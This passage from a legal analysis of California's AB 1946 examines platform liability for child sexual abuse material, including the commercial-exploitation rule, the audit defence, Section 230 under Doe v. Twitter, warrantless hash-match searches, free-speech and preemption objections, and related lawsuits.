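Section 3345.1 prohibits platforms from knowingly facilitating, aiding or abetting commercial sexual exploitation. A court must award between $1 million and $4 million for each act that the platform facilitated. The victim must have been a minor at the time, or a "nonminor dependent", which broadly means a young adult still in foster care.

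One report from any user can now be enough to establish knowledge. Previously, it took four consecutive months of reports from a person shown in the material. The reported material must have been CSAM that first appeared on the platform after 1 January 2025. A claimant can also prove knowledge in other ways, such as with internal emails.

The new rule does not require the reported image to show the claimant or to have any connection with commercial exploitation. Under a literal reading, a report of a parent's bath photograph of a toddler could establish knowledge in a lawsuit by a trafficked 15-year-old who has nothing to do with that family. A court would probably look for some link between the report and the exploitation, but the text does not mention one. If the rule is read literally, almost every large network will have the required knowledge soon after the law takes effect.

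Knowledge alone does not make a platform liable. The claimant must also prove two things:

- Someone tried to gain money, property or another benefit from a minor's sexual act.
- The platform deployed a system, design or feature that was "a substantial factor in causing minor users to be victims" of such exploitation.

The San Jose case would fail on both points, because the classmate who made the fake was not trying to make money and no minor performed a sexual act.

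A stronger case might involve payments inside an app. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary cited a 2022 Forbes report that TikTok viewers had urged girls on livestreams to perform acts bordering on child pornography and rewarded them with gifts redeemable for cash. A claimant could argue that the gift feature was a substantial factor, but she would still have to show that viewers had paid for a "sexual act".

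The Children's Advocacy Institute pointed to evidence about Meta. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that Instagram's recommendations connected users with accounts that advertised child sexual material for sale. In a federal lawsuit over social media addiction, the plaintiffs cited testimony that Meta suspended accounts for breaking its sex trafficking rules only after a 17th violation. Such a policy would be strong evidence that a company tolerated traffickers. But to win damages, a victim would also have to connect the policy to her own case, for example by showing that it let her trafficker keep an account.

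Section 3345.1 voids any waiver of its protections, so a platform cannot use its terms of service to take this claim away from users. Section 3273.67, which covers damages for mishandled reports, has no such clause.

### The audit defence

A platform can avoid liability under section 3345.1 if it proves that it did all of the following:

- It audited its designs, algorithms, practices and features at least twice a year for anything that could contribute to commercial sexual exploitation.
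- Within 30 days of completing an audit, it took action designed to reduce or eliminate the foreseeable risks.
- Within 90 days, it gave every member of its board a copy of the audit and a description of that action.
- It submitted the audits to the Attorney General, and to any district attorney, city attorney or county counsel who asked for them.

A platform that meets these conditions has a complete defence, even if one of its features caused a child's exploitation and the company knew about the problem. The action it takes after an audit must be "designed" to reduce the risk but does not have to succeed.

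AB 1946 does not require an outside auditor, set a deadline for submitting audits, or require the Attorney General to read or approve them. The quality of the audits therefore depends heavily on the company, and a superficial audit might satisfy the law. A careful one could reveal serious problems to the officials who can sue the company. TechNet and its allies listed the submission of audits to the Attorney General among their concerns but did not explain why.

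The Legislature said it kept the audits confidential to protect companies' proprietary information. Parents and researchers therefore cannot use them to compare platforms. A victim's lawyers would probably see the audits during a lawsuit, because a platform that relies on the defence has to prove what its audits covered and how it responded.

### Lawsuits so far

No enforcement action or damages claim under AB 1394 is publicly known as of early December 2026. Nobody can yet sue a platform for breaching AB 1946's new duties, which start on 1 January 2027. The lack of known cases does not show that platforms obeyed the 2023 law, because victims may not have known their rights and some disputes may have been settled privately.

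Public lawyers have used other laws against platforms in the meantime. Los Angeles County Counsel's *Complaint for Public Nuisance, Violations of California False Advertising Law* (2026) accuses the gaming company Roblox of exposing children to predators and misleading parents about safety. It alleges that the platform helped people distribute CSAM and lacked effective reporting tools. The county also relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers sue over business practices that break other laws, but it does not list AB 1394 among the laws it says Roblox broke.

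In the Roblox case, the county seeks up to $2,500 for each violation of the false advertising law. Roblox may well be a social media platform under AB 1946, because it has friend requests, direct messages and shared experiences. If it mishandled a report in 2027, the same county lawyers could seek up to $250,000 a day under that law, without having to prove that Roblox misled anyone.

Private claimants have also relied on other laws. Mealey's *Minors Sue XAI Over Grok's Alleged Creation Of Illegal Nude Images* (2026) reported that three minors filed a proposed class action in California federal court in March, accusing xAI of violating CSAM laws and the state's unfair competition law. They allege that Grok made the images, conduct that AB 1946 would not have prohibited.

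Meta, Google and TikTok filed three federal lawsuits in early November over another law in the September package, according to *California's new teen social media law challenged in court by Meta, TikTok and Google* (Lecher, 2026). They seek to block AB 1709, the law on addictive features for under-16s, before it takes effect in January.

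## Constitutional and federal-law objections

The biggest legal threat to AB 1946 is Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Under current case law, a court could well stop California from penalising a platform that fails to block a user's image. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government, is more likely to complicate criminal trials than to invalidate the law. The First Amendment is a real problem for the law as applied to some lawful pictures, including news and family photographs. The argument that the TAKE IT DOWN Act or section 2258A displaces AB 1946 is weak.

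No organisation formally opposed the bill, but TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce took a "concerns" position. TechNet sent their joint letter on 9 April 2026, three days after Wicks added the rewrite of the reporting rules, and promised more thorough comments later. By late June, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the groups had not contacted its staff directly or suggested amendments. In the letter, the groups raise the First and Fourth Amendments but do not mention Section 230.

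### Section 230 and *Doe v. Twitter*

Section 230 prohibits treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. It also bars liability under any state law inconsistent with this rule. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, for example, the person accused can sue the user but usually not Facebook.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied the rule to CSAM in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc.* (2025). The plaintiffs were the trafficked boy whose report Twitter, now X, rejected and a friend who appeared in the same video. The video drew more than 150,000 views before Twitter removed it, nine days after the first report.

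The court asked what each claim would have required Twitter to do. Section 230 bars a claim if a company could avoid liability only by monitoring or removing its users' posts.

| The boys' claim | Result | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter made CSAM too hard to report | May proceed | Twitter could improve its form without touching any post |
| Twitter did not promptly tell NCMEC about the video after reviewing it | May proceed | That duty does not require a company to monitor or remove posts |
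| Twitter left reported CSAM up while it investigated | Barred | Deciding what to remove is a publisher's job |
| Twitter's search tools helped people find CSAM | Barred | Telling innocent hashtags from harmful ones is also a publisher's job |
| Twitter knowingly benefited from sex trafficking | Barred | Twitter could have avoided the benefit only by removing posts |

The two surviving claims are still at an early stage. The court assumed that the boys' allegations were true and left Twitter's other defences under California law to the trial court.

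The boys asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. NCMEC's *Brief of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children* (2026) supported them, arguing that companies will not do enough about CSAM without the threat of liability. NCMEC had received more than 900 CyberTipline reports related to the boys' images, most recently in the week it filed the brief. The Court declined to hear the case, according to *Supreme Court Declines Crucial Twitter Lawsuit; Congress Must Step In*, a statement from NCOSE, the advocacy group whose lawyers represent the boys.

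Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so the Justice Department can still prosecute a company that knowingly distributes CSAM. NCOSE therefore went too far when it concluded that the largest technology companies can commit federal crimes without legal consequences.

### Which duties in AB 1946 survive Section 230

| Duty in AB 1946 | Likely result under *Doe v. Twitter* |
|---|---|
| Provide a clear reporting tool and repair it | Enforceable |
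| Answer the user in writing | Probably enforceable |
| Have a person review unmatched images | Uncertain |
| Block a reported image within 48 hours | Probably unenforceable if a user posted the image |
| Make reasonable efforts to block copies | Probably unenforceable for the same reason |
| Not knowingly facilitate commercial sexual exploitation | Depends on the feature at issue |

The reporting tool is the part of the law least vulnerable to legal challenge. The boys who sued Twitter complained that its reporting form required an account and an email address and did not cover private messages. The Ninth Circuit said that allowing reports about private messages would be an improvement that did not require monitoring. AB 1946 requires platforms to accept these reports unless the messages are end-to-end encrypted.

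The law professor Eric Goldman objects in *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230* that every plaintiff will now blame a "deficient reporting infrastructure" when the real complaint is that a post stayed up. AB 1946 limits this problem because a depicted individual who reported the image cannot sue over the reporting tool. But this also denies victims the claim that Section 230 most clearly allows, and leaves it mainly to government lawyers.

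The written replies are probably safe from challenge too, because they describe the platform's own actions. The final answer is slightly more open to challenge, because a platform that decides an image is CSAM but leaves it up cannot truthfully give any of the law's three answers. The only answer for CSAM states that the platform has blocked the image. The platform could argue that the law therefore forces it to remove the post. A court could avoid this problem by accepting any truthful answer.

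The duty to block material is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. In a lawsuit that boys brought against Twitter over a video, the Ninth Circuit repeated its rule that Section 230 makes a company immune for any activity that amounts to deciding whether to exclude users' material. California could reply that AB 1946 applies only after someone has reported an image, so the platform doesn't have to monitor anything. But the boys made a similar argument, that Twitter already knew about the video, and the court rejected it.

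The state's better reply is that the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act now requires platforms to remove many of the same images within 48 hours, so a state deadline of the same length is not "inconsistent" with federal policy. However, the Act relies on the FTC for enforcement and does not amend Section 230 to let states impose their own removal duties, so the state would need a court to read that permission into the Act.

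State courts may be no more sympathetic. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a divided California Supreme Court threw out an order requiring the review site Yelp to remove posts that a trial court had found defamatory.

Removing the blocking duty would eliminate most of the potential liability. In the earlier example, a platform that did not qualify for the lowest damages cap left a picture up for 10 days and could owe up to $2,325,000. Without the claims for late blocking, it could owe at most $200,000 (a $75,000 penalty for the late final answer and $125,000 in damages).

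The August amendments increased this exposure by expressly penalising a failure to block. The May version's penalties for a defective "reporting mechanism" were closer to the kind of claim *Doe v. Twitter* allows.

Section 230 may not cover images generated by a company's own AI. The law protects a company only for information that someone else provides, and a company is responsible for content it helps create. If Grok generates a fake nude of a 14-year-old and posts it on X, California could argue that X's own corporate group made the picture. X would probably answer that the user who typed the prompt provided it. The state has the better argument, since the user supplied only a request and perhaps a photograph, while the software produced the nudity.

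The human review requirement falls between the reporting tool and blocking requirements. The boys who sued Twitter did not claim that it had to review reported images, and the Ninth Circuit noted this when it let their NCMEC claim proceed. The court also describes a publisher as someone who reviews submitted material and decides whether to publish it. A platform could argue that AB 1946 compels the review part of that role. California could respond that looking at one reported picture is not monitoring a network, and that the review duty by itself leaves the platform free to keep the picture up.

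The rule against facilitating commercial sexual exploitation may survive for some features. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because Snap could have changed the filter without changing anyone's posts. A claim over cash gifts on children's livestreams is similar, since a platform could disable the gifts without changing the videos. A claim over recommendations is closer to the boys' failed claim about search tools.

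Congress made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking in 2018, but it covers civil lawsuits only if they are brought under a federal statute. The Ninth Circuit also requires proof that the platform itself took part in the trafficking. Ignoring reports is not enough, so California's rule that a single report can establish knowledge would not bring a claim within the exception.

The Senate Judiciary Committee did not discuss *Doe v. Twitter*, although the case had been decided eleven months earlier. Its staff referred to their 2023 analysis of AB 1394 and pointed to the lack of lawsuits against that law. The lack of lawsuits offers little reassurance, because AB 1394's longer deadline and weaker enforcement gave companies much less reason to challenge it.

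If a court strikes down the blocking duty, the severability clause in GovBuddy's copy of the act would keep the remaining provisions in force. Users would still have a reporting tool and a right to a response to their reports. Victims could still demand removal under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

### The Fourth Amendment and private searches

The Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search someone's private files. It does not apply to private companies acting on their own. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look at the contents again without a warrant because they learned only what the employees had already discovered. Under this private-search rule, the police may repeat a private search but may not go beyond it.

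Hash matching raises the question of whether a company has "searched" a file that none of its employees has opened. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a man's email attachments to known images. Google reported the attachments to NCMEC, and a San Diego officer opened them without a warrant. The court vacated the man's conviction because the officer saw more than anyone at Google had seen in that account.

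The Second Circuit reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Maher* (2024) about a Gmail file that the New York State Police had opened. Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don’t Negate 4th* (2024) shows that the court thought a hash match might well justify a warrant. The police, however, had not asked for one before opening the file. Maher still lost his appeal because the police had acted in good faith.

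Other courts disagree:

| May police open a hash-matched file without a warrant if no employee has viewed it? | Courts |
|---|---|
| Yes, if the match is exact | Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits |
| No | Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits |
| Undecided | D.C. Circuit |

In *United States v. Richard Brillhart* (2026), decided in July, the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that an officer who opened a file learned nothing significant because a Google employee had once viewed an identical one. Three weeks later, in *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026), the D.C. Circuit left the question open. Google's video tool also flags modified copies, and the judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match. Platforms that use perceptual hashes to detect cropped or compressed pictures face the same uncertainty.

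State and federal courts in California have disagreed about the same warrantless search. Prosecutors used evidence from the search to charge Wilson in both court systems. The state Court of Appeal upheld the search in November 2020, according to a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, but the Ninth Circuit ruled it unlawful the following year. Police should therefore get a warrant if they want their evidence to hold up in either court.

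### When a state order makes a search official

All these cases assume that the company searched voluntarily. The Eleventh Circuit noted that the private-search rule does not cover someone "acting as an agent of the Government". In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that made private railways test their crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents. It held that the Fourth Amendment applied, because the railways acted under government compulsion. (The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable.)

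This is the basis of TechNet's warning about overturned convictions. Suppose a man sends a 13-year-old an abuse photograph in an unencrypted message, and she reports it. The photograph matches no known hash, so state law requires an employee to look at it unless the platform blocks it first. Once the employee recognises it as child pornography, federal law requires the platform to report it to NCMEC, and the police charge the sender. He argues that California ordered a search of his message without a warrant.

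The defendant would probably lose. The girl had already opened the photograph and chose to report it, so the police can look at what she saw. The prosecutor could add that the platform was free to block the photograph without inspecting it, though the duty to send a final decision within seven days weakens that point. A defendant who posted an image publicly has an even weaker argument, because he cannot expect privacy in something anyone could see.

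The August amendment, which made hash matching optional, therefore helps only somewhat. If a platform chooses to match a reported file, prosecutors can more easily argue that the match was a private search. Human review is still compulsory for some images, but this is less of a problem because a user has normally seen the image first.

The duty to look for copies is riskier, although neither the industry letter nor the Senate Judiciary Committee raised it. If a platform scans private messages for copies and finds one in a stranger's account, no private person has reported that copy, and the stranger could plausibly argue that California ordered the search. The 2023 law contained the same duty, but AB 1946 enforces it with large public penalties.

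Platforms can reduce this risk by reading the law to require a search of public posts only, which its definition of "block" supports. They can still scan private messages under their own policies, though prosecutors would need to show that the scan was voluntary.

A successful objection would normally exclude evidence from one trial but leave AB 1946 in force. Courts often admit the evidence even if the search was illegal. In *Johnson*, a detective opened three or four of about 220 reported files before asking for a warrant. A magistrate judge told him he did not need one, and he then viewed the rest. The D.C. Circuit assumed that the first viewing was illegal but upheld the conviction, partly because the detective had relied on the judge in good faith. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Illinois v. Krull* (1987) to police who had relied on a state law that a court later struck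 down.

### Pressure to remove lawful speech

AB 1946 penalises platforms for leaving CSAM up but not for removing lawful pictures. Critics of such laws argue that companies will remove anything doubtful. TechNet and its allies warned that the 48-hour deadline would "likely have significant unintended consequences", but their letter gave no examples of lawful posts that a platform had removed.

*Smith v. California* (1959) is the most useful precedent for this objection. A Los Angeles ordinance punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know their contents. The Supreme Court struck it down because booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books.

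AB 1946 is easier to defend than that ordinance. A platform must block an image only after someone reports it, and only if there is a "reasonable basis to believe" that it is CSAM. Many large networks already ban most nudity, so the law may change little for them.

The objection is stronger for networks that allow adult content, such as X. Suppose a 19-year-old posts a nude picture of herself, and a hostile user reports that she is 16. The reviewer cannot tell whether the report is true. Because the "reasonable basis" standard requires less certainty than knowledge and the platform has two days to decide, it will probably remove the picture. The state could have reduced this risk by letting uploaders prove their age and by requiring platforms to restore lawful pictures.

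The Senate Judiciary Committee thought combating CSAM could justify discouraging some lawful content, but left the question to the courts. The later deletion of "reasonably appears to be" did not make it easier to judge a person's age.

The sponsor mainly answered that platforms already know how to act and choose not to. The Children's Advocacy Institute pointed out that YouTube can recognise a copyrighted song when someone uploads it. The comparison is fair for known abuse images, which software can match in the same way, but not for a new picture of a stranger whose age nobody at the company knows.

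Even a platform that applies AB 1946 correctly might have to remove lawful speech. In 2016 Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph because it showed a nude nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack, then restored it after public protest. AB 1946 has no exception for news, so if a user in California reported a similar photograph of an identifiable child in 2027, a platform might have to block it permanently.

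A challenge to the whole law on these grounds would probably fail. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required challengers to weigh a law's unconstitutional applications against its lawful ones, and most of what AB 1946 targets has no First Amendment protection. A news organisation or parent would have a much better chance challenging the law's application to a single photograph.

Platforms could also object that the state compels them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make social media companies report to the state on how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. AB 1946 requires only that a platform answer a user about one reported image. A court would probably see this answer as ordinary information about how a company handled a complaint.

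### Whether other federal laws displace AB 1946

Federal law overrides state law if Congress says so, if federal law has taken over a whole field of regulation, or if the two laws conflict. Section 230 expressly overrides inconsistent state laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no clause overriding state laws, and a platform can comply with both that Act and AB 1946.

A platform's best argument is that AB 1946 upsets a balance Congress chose, because it omits the signature and the statement about consent that federal law requires, and it lets people other than the FTC sue. But consent is irrelevant to CSAM, so a statement about it would serve little purpose. States have also long had their own laws against the sexual exploitation of children, and courts are reluctant to assume that Congress displaced those laws without saying so.

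The Senate Judiciary Committee thought that aligning the bill with the Act "should prevent, rather than invite" claims of preemption. The shared 48-hour limit helps because a platform never has to choose between two removal deadlines in an ordinary case. However, it does not resolve the Section 230 objection, which concerns who may impose a removal duty, not how long a platform has to comply.

Section 2258A is even less likely to invalidate AB 1946, which does not change what companies must send to NCMEC, when they must send it or how long they must preserve it. Section 2258A's clause on searching for CSAM limits only the federal duty and does not forbid states from imposing their own.

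A platform could still argue that Congress kept searches voluntary so that prosecutors could use the results, and that a state order to inspect files undermines this aim. The argument was stronger against the May version, which required hash matching. It would become somewhat stronger again if a court excluded evidence because AB 1946 had compelled the search.

### Lawsuits since September 2026

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit challenging AB 1946 is publicly known. Technology companies have challenged two other California laws, and some of their arguments could reappear in a case about AB 1946.

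The suits by Meta, Google and TikTok over AB 1709, the law on addictive features, rely on the First Amendment and Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. Lecher quotes Meta's complaint that the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech". Decisions in these cases could clarify how far Section 230 protects platform design, which matters for AB 1946's rule on commercial sexual exploitation. They would be less relevant to CSAM, since AB 1709 restricts feeds of lawful posts.

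The trade group NetChoice is challenging AB 56, which requires mental health warnings on social media. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports NetChoice's argument that the state cannot force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. That argument applies poorly to AB 1946, because a platform's reply to a user contains the platform's own findings, not a message written by the state.

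Companies have good reasons not to sue over AB 1946 yet. Few would want to ask a court for permission to leave reported abuse images online. A platform can also wait until a government lawyer or a victim sues it and then raise Section 230 immunity as a defence, as Twitter did.
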